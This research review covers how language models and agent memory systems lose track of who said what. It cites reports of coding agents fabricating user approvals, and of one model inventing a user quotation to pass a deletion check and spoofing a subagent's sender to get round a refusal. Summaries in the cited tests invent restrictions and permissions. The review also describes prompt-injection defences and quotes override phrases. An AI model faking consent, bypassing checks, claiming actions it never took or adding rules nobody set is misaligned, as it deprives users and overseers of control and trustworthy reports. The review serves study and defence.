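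Belief in these unrelated names, which would be the control events in a study of imagination inflation, rose by about half the scale. The damage looks more like losing part of the ability to tell invention from reality than like growing surer of a particular event.

Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the version of the model from before post-training, then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The probabilities were then 25% for Harry Potter and 18% for the Tyrell Corporation. Putting a neutral tag before each document cut the average for well-known fictional names from 51.7% to 25.7%, but the model also showed less of the intended behaviour. The tag didn't indicate whether a document was true, so it may have helped just by letting the model distinguish the synthetic documents from other text.

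A closer test of imagination inflation would train a model on half of the hypothetical scenarios it had written and use the other half as controls. Comparing this with training on another model's versions of the same scenarios would show whether having written the text makes any difference.

### Copying without acknowledgement

When a user asks for a new idea, a model may offer one from its training texts without credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 research documents written by language models for similarities to existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the overlap.

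Earlier evaluations asked experts how novel such ideas were, which doesn't require searching for a particular original. The higher scrutiny makes the 24% hard to compare with the rate for human researchers. A close match also doesn't prove that the model learned the idea from that paper. The model could have learned it from a later article about the same method, or arrived at it by combining familiar ideas.

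Investigators with access to the training texts can search them for the original. OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output. It looks for the longest word-for-word matches, which makes the search fast but means it can easily miss reworded passages.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with program code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each changed name breaks a long match into short fragments that many other programs share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than another method did. It would probably miss the source of a paraphrased research idea for the same reason. Even an exact match only shows that the passage was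 in the training texts, not that the model would have written something different without it.

This copying resembles cryptomnesia in that someone else's idea appears as a new one, but the cause is probably different. A person who plagiarises unconsciously met the idea on a particular occasion and may still remember something about it when told to think about sources. A model that never learned to connect the idea with a paper cannot recover the source this way. Telling it to be careful might still lead it to avoid famous ideas or, if it has a search tool, to check for earlier work.

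## Keeping sources apart from one session to the next

Pretraining does little to reward a model for learning where a claim came from, but software that saves notes between sessions can record a source next to each claim, though many memory systems don't. A claim goes through several steps between the original conversation and the prompt where a model reads it again, and its source can disappear at any of them.

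### From a conversation to a later prompt

In the first step, extraction, a language model records facts from the conversation that seem worth keeping. According to *Agent Zero Memory*, Mem0 does this for each pair of messages. The model sees the user's words and the assistant's together, so it has to identify who made each claim. Most of the models Ranjan and colleagues tested were poor at this after only ten word pairs.

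Extraction can also record a guess as a fact. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes facts that users state from attributes that a model derives from those facts. If a user asks for a vegetarian menu for a dinner party, the request is a fact, but "the user is vegetarian" is an inference, which is wrong if only a guest is vegetarian. If the system saves both as plain sentences about the user, the assistant can't tell them apart in a later session. It might then say "you told me you're vegetarian", attributing its own guess to the user.

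Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. The system created 96% of them without being asked. It based 84% directly on what the user said. Some of the other 16% may be sensible inferences, but the user never stated them.

The next step is condensing, which often combines several facts into one. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The user may have mentioned the move in one session and the job in another without connecting them. In that case, both facts come from the user but the model added the "because", so no single source label would be right for the whole sentence.

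To store the result, Mem0 compares each new fact with similar ones it already holds, and a model decides whether to add the new fact or to update or delete an old one. An update replaces the old text. *PACMI* (2026) describes a comparison system that changed a user's home city from Berlin to Singapore and could no longer retrieve where the user had lived before. The update had erased the user's original statement along with the outdated fact.

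Keeping every version causes a different problem, because outdated values can end up in the prompt. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined the memories that software inserts into a prompt, before any model answers. When the system didn't link new facts to the ones they replaced, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value. When it did, it could mark the old value as history without deleting it, and none of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. Linking depended on the system recognising that two facts were about the same thing, which it did much less reliably in ordinary conversations than in the researchers' artificial ones.

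The software then retrieves memories whose words or meaning resemble the current request, but resemblance is weak evidence of where a memory came from or whom it concerns. In the same study, 223 requests mentioned a first name that several people shared, and in 145 of these the system retrieved a fact about the wrong person. The right fact still ranked first in 94 of the 145, so a model could have answered correctly without anyone noticing the retrieval error.

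Finally, the software pastes the retrieved memories into the new prompt. If it pastes only the sentence and leaves out the source label stored in the database, the model can't use the label.

Mistakes made early in this process can be hard to undo. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, traced 300 wrong answers to the step where each error began. When the conversation didn't contain the answer and the assistant should have declined to give one, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote the memory. That figure includes unjustified inferences stored as facts, but also fabricated and overgeneralised memories, so it doesn't show how often a stored inference was the cause.

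### Summaries within one session

Compaction does much of this in a single step by replacing older turns with a summary, and it may happen several times during a long task. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

Agents also differ in who they say wrote the summary. Codex attributes it to "another language model" (*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, 2026), while an Anthropic-style prompt in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tells the model that it wrote the transcript and will continue the task itself. Both apply one statement of authorship to the whole summary. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was more willing to abandon its first answer when told that another model had given it. If summaries work the same way, Codex's wording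 should make a model more willing to question the summary, though the wording is false whenever the same model continues.

Some instructions separate the sources better. The summary prompt in *CompactionRL* (2026) has the model list all of the user's messages and explicit requests as a separate item, and the software keeps the most recent tool results word for word. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent whose instructions tell it to distinguish actions it has issued from effects it has observed. Without this distinction, a summary could state as fact that a file was exported when the agent had only issued the export command and had not seen the saved file.

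Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether summaries contain rules that nobody set. Small open models worked on simulated office and coding tasks, and a ledger specified which actions needed approval. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, the software deleted the history, and a new instance of the model continued from the summary alone. On tasks set aside for testing, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3 8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that the record did not support. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively.

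The true rates may be higher. The two AI readers who made these judgements saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more unsupported statements than the AI readers did. Chu also notes that OpenAI has reported similar cases from training, including one in which a model followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented.

In one of Chu's cases, Ben Mehta approved a name change and later withdrew his approval. According to the summary, he had approved it on one condition. The next instance made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced that sentence in the summary with neutral filler and reran the task from the same point, the instance never made the change.

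Across 120 runs in which the summary contained a false permission, replacing the false sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. A later set showed a smaller reduction, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. False restrictions were harder to undo. In the main planned test, the next instance asked for approval in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 after the edit, a difference that could easily be chance. Stating the true permission stopped most of these requests, so an agent may still ask after a false rule is removed because it doesn't know what it is allowed to do.

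Many of the false permissions were mistakes about sources. Chu traced 42 of them and found that 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (about changes to scheduled jobs). The summary kept the remark but omitted that the speaker lacked that authority. Another 18 followed an approval that someone had given and then withdrawn.

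Chu made false restrictions rarer by changing one sentence in the system prompt. The original sentence was "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that specified where such requirements come from, and the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on the test tasks. The agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### What memory benchmarks measure

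Developers usually compare memory systems on three benchmarks, LongMemEval, LoCoMo and BEAM. All three ask questions about long conversations and score the answers.

The 500-question LongMemEval benchmark comes closest to testing source tracking, because it has separate categories for things the user said and things the assistant said. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) reports results for each category, using GPT-4o to write the memories, answer the questions and judge the answers.

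| Type of question | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 70 | 100.0% |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 73.2% |
| A user preference | 30 | 90.0% |
| A fact that later changed | 78 | 96.2% |
| Several sessions combined | 133 | 84.2% |
| Dates and order of events | 133 | 87.2% |

Questions about the assistant's own statements make up 11% of the test but about a quarter of the errors. Joshi doesn't say why, but it may be because Eywa, like most memory systems, was built mainly to remember the user. A system that stores little of what it said will have difficulty recognising its own suggestion when the user repeats it a month later.

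Even these categories don't test source judgements directly. A question such as "Which restaurant did you recommend?" identifies the speaker, so the system only has to recall the content. A system that stored the content could answer every question in both categories without recording who said it. The newer *Agent Zero Memory* reaches 95.6% on LongMemEval but reports only overall accuracy, so its score doesn't show whether it remembers both speakers' statements equally well.

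LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations between simulated people, so it has no assistant whose claims a system could confuse with a user's. Its 1,986 questions cover single facts, combinations of facts, dates and general knowledge, and include 446 adversarial questions that a system should decline to answer because the conversation doesn't support an answer. Published comparisons usually leave out the adversarial questions, as Joshi does. Judging by the errors that Ha and colleagues traced, these questions are the most likely to expose a stored inference.

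BEAM has ten categories, including contradictions, updated facts, summaries and questions the system should decline, but none tests whether the system can identify who made a claim. The BEAM-100K version has 400 questions and 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each.

An assistant can answer any of these questions correctly and still have the source wrong. If a saved note wrongly says that the user chose Riverside Hall, the assistant will correctly name the venue under discussion but be wrong about who proposed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it. They reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to answer.

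Yang and colleagues likewise note that most earlier memory benchmarks don't require a system to track who said what to whom. On their test with groups of users, plain keyword search over the messages scored 43.2%, less than three points below the best dedicated memory system. They conclude that current systems discard much of the information that group conversations depend on.

More direct tests have begun to appear, but each covers only part of the problem. Deng and Sinchaisri looked for facts about the wrong person, and Chu looked for permissions and restrictions that the record didn't support. Liu and Zhao checked whether the conversation supported each saved memory. None of them asked an assistant in a later session whether a remembered claim had come from the user or from itself, and scored its answers for sensitivity and response bias.

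### Three systems that keep the original words

A memory system can guard against losing a claim's source by saving the original text and linking each derived claim to it. MEMIR, Eywa and Agent Zero Memory do this, but they enforce the link at different points.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a memory system designed around the source-monitoring framework of Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. MEMIR divides a conversation into short verbatim passages called spans. A language model then writes claims based on the spans, and every claim must point to at least one of them. MEMIR also stores names, dates and topics as search aids, but only claims count as facts. When a search finds a span or a search aid, MEMIR passes it to the answering model only as part of a claim linked to it. The answering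 model receives the selected claims with their evidence and is told to report insufficient evidence if they don't answer the question.

On BEAM-100K, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system, SimpleMem. About a third of the gap came from questions that the systems should have declined to answer, where MEMIR scored 37.5 and SimpleMem 12.5. A rule against unsupported claims should help most on these questions, though MEMIR still failed on most of them.

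On LoCoMo, MEMIR scored highest on most types of question but not on those that combine several facts, where an AI judge gave it 70.2% and a system called NEMORI 74.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that MEMIR organises the evidence well but leaves the reasoning across claims to the answering model.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time: the claims, the search aids, the rule that links search results to claims, and the grouping of each claim with its evidence. They conclude that all four contribute. Without the claims, for example, the model had to infer facts from whatever passages the search returned. But these tests measured answer quality, so they can't show whether removing a part made the system confuse sources. MEMIR's evaluation doesn't score source judgements, although the system is based on a theory of source monitoring.

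MEMIR's types distinguish original words from derived claims, but they don't distinguish the user's words from the assistant's. "How about Riverside Hall?" is a verbatim span whoever said it. Even if the assistant said it, a claim that the user chose the hall could cite that span and satisfy the rule that every claim must cite one.

Eywa saves the raw evidence before any model derives a claim from it, and keeps it unchanged unless the user has it deleted. Each record can include the speaker's role and the time. Simple programs then mark dates, amounts, names and similar details. A language model proposes facts, and a set of rules checks that each fact's wording overlaps with the source text, that exact values match, that the person concerned appears in the text, and that the fact preserves any negation or uncertainty. The last check should stop "I might move the launch to June" from becoming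 "The launch is in June".

In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the facts had too little in common with the source or contained invented values. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to compare, so only the looser checks could test them. A word-overlap rule might well accept the sentence about moving to Boston for a job, since nearly all of its words come from the user. But if a bad fact gets through, the original words are still available, so someone can correct it.

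Agent Zero Memory gives each item a time, a pointer to the evidence and a label for its origin, such as a document, a dialogue or an inference. Labelling inferences guards against storing a guess as something the user said. The dialogue label doesn't show whether the user or the assistant was speaking, but the evidence pointer leads back to the conversation turn, which does. The system may cite only items it has opened while searching for the current answer, and it must decline if it can't support that answer.

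With this design, the software can ensure that a cited item exists and that the model opened it, but not that the item supports the answer, so *Agent Zero Memory* goes too far when it states that the design rules out fabrication. The model could also have reached its answer without relying on the item and cited it afterwards, as in the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues studied.

The table shows the three systems' results on the benchmarks that at least two of them share. MEMIR's LoCoMo figure is a weighted average of its results on the four question types.

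| System | LoCoMo | Answering model | LongMemEval | Answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIR | 83% | GPT-4.1 mini | not tested | – |
| Eywa | 90.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | GPT-4o |
| Agent Zero Memory | 93.6% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | GPT-5.5 |

These scores are weak evidence of which design is best, because the choice of model can matter as much as the differences between systems. Eywa's LoCoMo score fell from 90.2% to 84.1% when Kimi K2.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 for writing memories and answering questions. Eywa also scored 81.5% on a test called BEAM, but this can't be compared with MEMIR's 48.3 because Eywa's test had 35 conversations and 700 questions and used different models and scoring from MEMIR's.

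The scores also don't show that keeping sources is what makes a system accurate. *Agent Zero Memory* reports that limiting the system to searching only by meaning or only by wording lowers its score by 1.2 to 1.8 points. It doesn't report results without the origin labels or the citation rule.

### What a link to the source leaves open

A memory's citations don't always show whether the conversation supports it. Liu and Zhao audited 400 memories that two memory-writing programs had produced from existing test conversations. They first compared each memory only with the passages it cited, then added other relevant passages from earlier in the conversation. Nearly 60% of the memories whose citations looked insufficient had support elsewhere, but between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported even after the wider search.

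A second model could check each memory before the system saves it, but the models that Liu and Zhao tested did this badly. Given only the citations, Qwen3 30B accepted 90.4% of the supported memories and 84.6% of the unsupported ones. Treating acceptance of a supported memory as a hit gives a d′ of about 0.3, so the check barely separated the two groups. Given more of the conversation and an instruction to verify each part of the memory, the model accepted 90.7% and 76.9%, for a d′ of about 0.6. The sample included only 78 unsupported memories, and the drop in their acceptance rate was not statistically significant.

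Liu and Zhao also found that asking a model to verify additional details, all of them true, could make it more likely to reject a valid memory, apparently because each extra check is another chance to make a mistake.

Even a perfect link establishes only who said something. Joshi notes that a user may say something false, ambiguous or sarcastic, and that Eywa can preserve the statement and its source without determining whether it is true. Suppose the user says Riverside Hall holds 300 people, and the assistant later finds a page that gives its capacity as 200. If the assistant has stored only "Riverside Hall holds 300 people", it may treat the page as wrong or silently replace the old figure. If it has also stored that the user gave the figure from memory, it can point out the difference and ask the venue.

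## Reports of misattribution in deployed systems

Memory systems lose track of where claims came from when they condense a conversation, but users of coding agents have reported similar mistakes within a single session. In the best-known cases, the agent wrote an instruction, followed it, and then attributed it to the user. Most of these reports are a screenshot and a short account by someone doing ordinary work. They can show that the mistake happens and what followed from it, but not how often it happens. They also seldom establish the cause, because users rarely see the exact input that the software sent to the model.

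### Instructions nobody typed

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January involving Anthropic's coding agent. Dwyer had asked it to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It listed five typos, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft. When he asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the typos and published the article again. Dwyer usually ran the agent with its permission checks turned off, which may be why nothing stopped the first deployment.

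In the other case, Claude Code had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that Dwyer would check the missing routes manually.

In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected two more cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed the user had given this order. In the other, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

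Edward James Young reported a similar pattern that month in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. He and a colleague had left the agent to monitor training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message headed "Human:" asking for a change in how it monitored the runs, and then made the change. They saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Someone who replied to Young described a case from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes and update a project file. A notice appeared that a background agent had finished, followed by "Yes, please commit" and an instruction to change one of the project's default settings. Claude had already started reading a file when the user interrupted to say he hadn't typed that message. Unlike in Dwyer's case, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's.

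### What the raw log would show

People who discussed these cases proposed three main explanations. These make different predictions about the raw log, which records what the harness sent to the model and what the model generated.

| Explanation | What the log would contain | When the error would occur |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled a message | Text that no person typed, under the user role | Whenever the harness handles that kind of message, probably with several models |
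| The model wrote a user message and believed it | The text inside the model's own output, under the assistant role | With the same model in different harnesses |
| The context window was nearly full | Either of the above, after a very long conversation | More often as the window fills up |

A model that answers "you said that" is reading its input correctly if the harness is at fault, but if the model is at fault, it has wrongly written the message and then misjudged who wrote it. Chat software normally ends a reply when the model generates the special token that opens a user's turn. Writing "Human:" in ordinary letters, or just a sentence in the user's voice, doesn't trigger this stop. The text then stays in the assistant's turn, where the probe results of Ye and colleagues suggest its style may make it seem like the user's.

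The third explanation concerns when errors happen rather than how, so it can be true alongside either of the others.

Dwyer first thought the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model was so confident. After his April article drew wide attention, he added an update reporting that several readers doubted this because people had seen similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The update also mentions that the errors seemed to occur as conversations approached the context window limit.

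Dwyer's screenshots don't settle the question because they show the conversation as displayed, not the log. "Please deploy" would be odd in a model's reasoning, which usually reads like notes on a task. But the harness could have mislabelled some other text, such as a message between agents. He suspected that Claude Code had begun to use more subagents (additional copies of the model that handle parts of a task).

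Young's cases fit the second explanation better, because there is no obvious reason why a harness that only filed a message under the wrong role would also add a visible heading. In the March case, the screen marked "Yes, please commit" with the same symbol as Claude's replies and the user's real message with a different one. This suggests the software had recorded the approval as the model's output. The notice about the background agent may have prompted the approval, since the notice arrived where the user's answer would normally come.

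The case of "Shall I commit this progress?" is harder to explain, because the question would not have been an approval even if the harness had labeled it as a user message.

### Cases where the cause is clearer

The user report *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. After the agent offered several options, a message with a date and time appeared, choosing option B. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as though he had. Cursor staff identified two causes.

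According to a staff member, an error in Cursor's harness was adding "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." even after complete replies. In its replies, the model was also copying the labels that Cursor puts around users' messages, so its own text looked like a message from the user. Together, these faults caused a loop of requests that used up part of the user's paid allowance. Cursor later said that the first fault was much less common in newer versions, but that it was still tracking the second.

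In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that treated scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other services as keyboard input. These messages could therefore approve an action that was waiting for the user's permission. The fault was only in the harness, because a model that accepted such an approval would have been correctly following the labels it was given.

Mislabelling may also explain a complaint about a search assistant running on Claude 3.7. After searching the web, the assistant kept telling the user that he was "showing" it the results, as though he had uploaded the same files with every message. The problem had gone away for a while and then returned. If the software put the search results in a user message each time, as Anthropic's format does with tool results, the model's mistake was understandable.

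The best evidence for an error by the model comes from a fault that users could reproduce. In July 2026, people found that certain unfinished prompts led Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 to continue the user's message instead of answering it. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) produced several hundred of these replies. Whenever he asked a follow-up question, the model denied writing the text and attributed it to him. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes the same denial.

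Nicholls and others could trigger the fault through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, and at the start of a conversation, so it did not require a coding harness or a nearly full context window. A formatting error is still possible, because Anthropic's servers convert the messages into tokens. By early August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the fault reliably in Opus 5. He suspected that Anthropic had fixed it, but the company had not commented publicly.

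Even the replies written as if by Nicholls contained expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing". A model that recognised its own style should have had some reason to doubt that he wrote them. The text's resemblance to a user's request or confession apparently influenced the attribution more than its style did.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has published no explanation of Dwyer's January cases. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces a wider set of complaints to three changes in its software. None of these changes concerned who had said what, and the earliest dates from 4 March.

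One of the three, a bug introduced on 26 March, did affect the model's record of its own work. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its actions. This could have added to the confusion in some sessions in late March, but the bug didn't affect Opus 4.7, the model Young was using when he saw one of the self-written messages. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, even with access to its own code and records, so users' diagnoses from screenshots deserve caution.

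In July, Anthropic addressed false approvals more directly by changing the notices that Claude Code sends when a background task finishes. The notices now include a statement that no human has provided any input. According to the release note, this is meant to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on", which implies that Anthropic had seen such approvals or at least considered them likely. The change also fits the March case, in which the invented "yes" followed this kind of notice.

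*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentator's review of 58 releases, describes related changes. A message from another session no longer carries the user's authority, and the receiving agent rejects any approval in it. An agent can assign work to a subagent, but the software doesn't treat the agent's message as human consent. These rules depend on how a message arrived rather than on its wording, so they work even if the model is wrong about who sent the message.

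Developers can now also label their own notices more accurately. On 28 May, Anthropic began to allow messages with the role "system" in the middle of a conversation. Until then, a developer would usually have put such a notice in a user message, which the model treats as coming from the user.

The new label doesn't always identify the speaker, though. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* recommends that, for most models, developers also use a system message to pass on anything the user types while Claude is working. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are exceptions because their training against malicious instructions in tool results can lead them to ignore a system message directly after a tool result. For these models, the user's words go in a user message after the tool result. The same user input may therefore arrive under different roles, depending on the model.

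### Approvals that users never gave

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes several cases from the company's internal use. In one, the software required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. It needed the computing power the deletion would free up, and it had mentioned the deletion before the user sent any approval.

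In another case, the user told the model to "post" a code review. A subagent refused to post it without direct orders from the user, and the model noted in its reasoning that "a peer's message isn't consent". The model then started a new subagent with a message that named the user as its sender and as the author of the review. A separate safety check blocked the command.

In the second case, the model's reasoning shows that it knew the new subagent might treat the message as the user's instruction and used this to get around the refusal, so this is not a failure of source monitoring. The false quotation is harder to classify, because a model could produce the same words by misremembering what the user said or by making them up to pass a check. Anthropic lists both cases under attempts to work around restrictions. One person who replied to Young raised a related worry, that a model could reconcile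 obedience with cutting corners by inventing a user who permits it.

A third case has less of an apparent motive. The model was counting consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count, but it had made up both the message and the user's name.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring found attempts to work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and erratic behaviour such as the invented praise in fewer than 0.001%. These figures are for whole categories of behaviour, so they don't give a rate for invented user messages. They also include only what an automated monitor flagged in the company's internal traffic, some of which was test conversations. Even at a rate of one case in 100,000 completions, a service that produces 10 million completions a day would have 100 cases a day.

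Users' reports are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months. He suggested that it might recur every so often and that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If the agent invents approval for something the user wanted anyway, the user probably won't report it. Publicity increases reporting, since readers of a popular article search their own sessions for examples.

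### Actions that never happened

Models sometimes also cite events they invented as the source of a claim. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples from users of OpenAI's o3 in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user, looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, reported that the model claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details it had invented. The model told another user that about a third of alternate candidates for a Fulbright scholarship eventually receive funding. When he asked for its sources, they included private chats and in-person question sessions.

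In these cases the model attributed its own guess to the world. If a model planning the product launch falsely said it had phoned Riverside Hall and confirmed the booking, the harness might save this as information from the venue. Such a claim is easier to check in the raw log than the authorship of an ambiguous message, because a phone call would require a tool and the log would record its use.

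A model's false claim to have done something is harder to catch when it did part of it. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a model that said it had "reread" a file after setting a limit that left out four-fifths of it. It read 30 lines each of the first two times and 15 the next. The log would contain a real command to read the file, so checking only for the command would wrongly confirm the claim.

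Newer models may make such claims less often. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to invent inputs or to say falsely that it had completed a task. However, it was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

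## Changing models to keep sources, and testing whether it works

Anthropic's rules about approvals in Claude Code change the software around the model, but researchers have also tried to change the models themselves. Most of these researchers want to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for a model to obey. So they test whether a model obeys the right text, and rarely ask it who made a claim.

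### A role label on every token

A role tag marks only where a message begins and ends. The model converts each token in the message into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same whoever wrote the token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) builds a formal argument on this property. A token's embedding doesn't show whether the token came from a trusted source, so the model has to infer this from the surrounding text.

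Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add the missing label to each token:

embedding of a token = W(word) + S(role)

W is the model's usual table of word embeddings. S is a table with one row for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. The model learns S during finetuning, along with its other weights. For Llama 3 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, S adds only 16,384 parameters to the model's roughly 8 billion.

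The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, then gave it documents containing an instruction to print the word "hacked". The model resisted 66% of these attacks with role embeddings, and 51% when special tokens marked the parts of the prompt instead. The gap was widest for an attack that exploits confusion about speakers by putting a fake reply from the model in the document, followed by a fake new request. The model resisted this attack 40% of the time with role embeddings and 7% with special tokens. After training that included attacks, both versions resisted about 99% of the familiar kinds, but role embeddings still helped against new variants (90% compared with 83%).

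Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair through 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Instructions keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so the model has no extra parameters to learn. A rotated embedding is always at right angles to the original. Of the eight angles the researchers tried on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees worked best.

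To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction either among the model's instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the unrelated instruction when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data. None of the training examples contained attacks.

| Model | Special tokens and an explanatory prompt | Role embeddings | Rotated embeddings |
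|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

Role embeddings did no better than special tokens here, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. Both teams tested Llama 2 13B on the fake-reply attack, but role embeddings stopped 40% of attacks in one study and about 1% in the other. The teams used different versions of the training data and different prompts. If those differences explain the gap, the benefit of role embeddings is fragile.

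The added vector may fade as the model processes the text. Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were perfect at the start with either method, but in later layers the role embeddings gave little advantage over an ordinary model, while the rotation kept the two kinds of text easier to separate. The rotation also affected behaviour, as the model obeyed an injected instruction almost twice as often when the instruction had ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones.

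The rotation takes almost no computation, but developers have to finetune the whole model to use it, which took at most three hours on eight high-end chips. The models' ordinary answers were mostly about as good as before. One exception was Mistral 7B, which carried out 25% of the legitimate instructions in the separation test, compared with 45% without the rotation. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable measure, since Mistral's score on a general test of answer quality rose slightly.

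### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also control how much the model draws on each source. Their four labels cover the system, the model's own earlier words, the user and other trusted content, and untrusted data. They add an embedding for each label, as Wu and colleagues did, and then change the attention score that governs how strongly token i draws on an earlier token j:

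score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the usual attention score, which measures how well a query vector q from one token matches a key vector k from the other; d is the number of entries in each vector. B is a learned table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of token labels rᵢ and rⱼ. Its entries start out strongly negative where the model's or user's tokens attend to untrusted data, and zero elsewhere. Because attention weights grow exponentially with the score, a penalty of 5 would cut an untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, to less than 1% of its normal level.

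On three sets of unfamiliar attacks, this design cut the success rate to 0.03% or less in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The same finetuning without the new components left success rates of up to 18%. When the researchers set B to zero in the trained Llama 3 8B, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, more than before this training. The labels in the embeddings therefore gave little protection by themselves.

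The penalty has a serious drawback for keeping track of sources because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it suppresses facts as well as instructions. In their training examples of attacks, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, and the document around it counted as trusted. A real harness can identify a page as external, but not which of its sentences is malicious. If it labelled the whole event page in the launch example as untrusted, the model could hardly use the $40 price, let alone remember where it found it.

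### What training on roles teaches

A label helps only if training teaches the model to use it, and a model can often do well in training by learning something else. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to prioritize system instructions. The system message told the model when to refuse a request. They then added "Ignore the constraints and give the user exactly what they ask for" to either the user's message or the system message.

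A model that respects roles should ignore this sentence from the user but take it seriously from the system. The trained model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system. Before training, the rates were 100% and 74%, so the model had been more sensitive to the role. It apparently learned to ignore the sentence wherever it appeared.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. The model got better at resisting several kinds of attack, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user texts. It had learned that it should usually carry out certain tasks, such as checking grammar. After the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, the model's success rate against one set of attempts to extract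 a secret rose from 33% to 96%.

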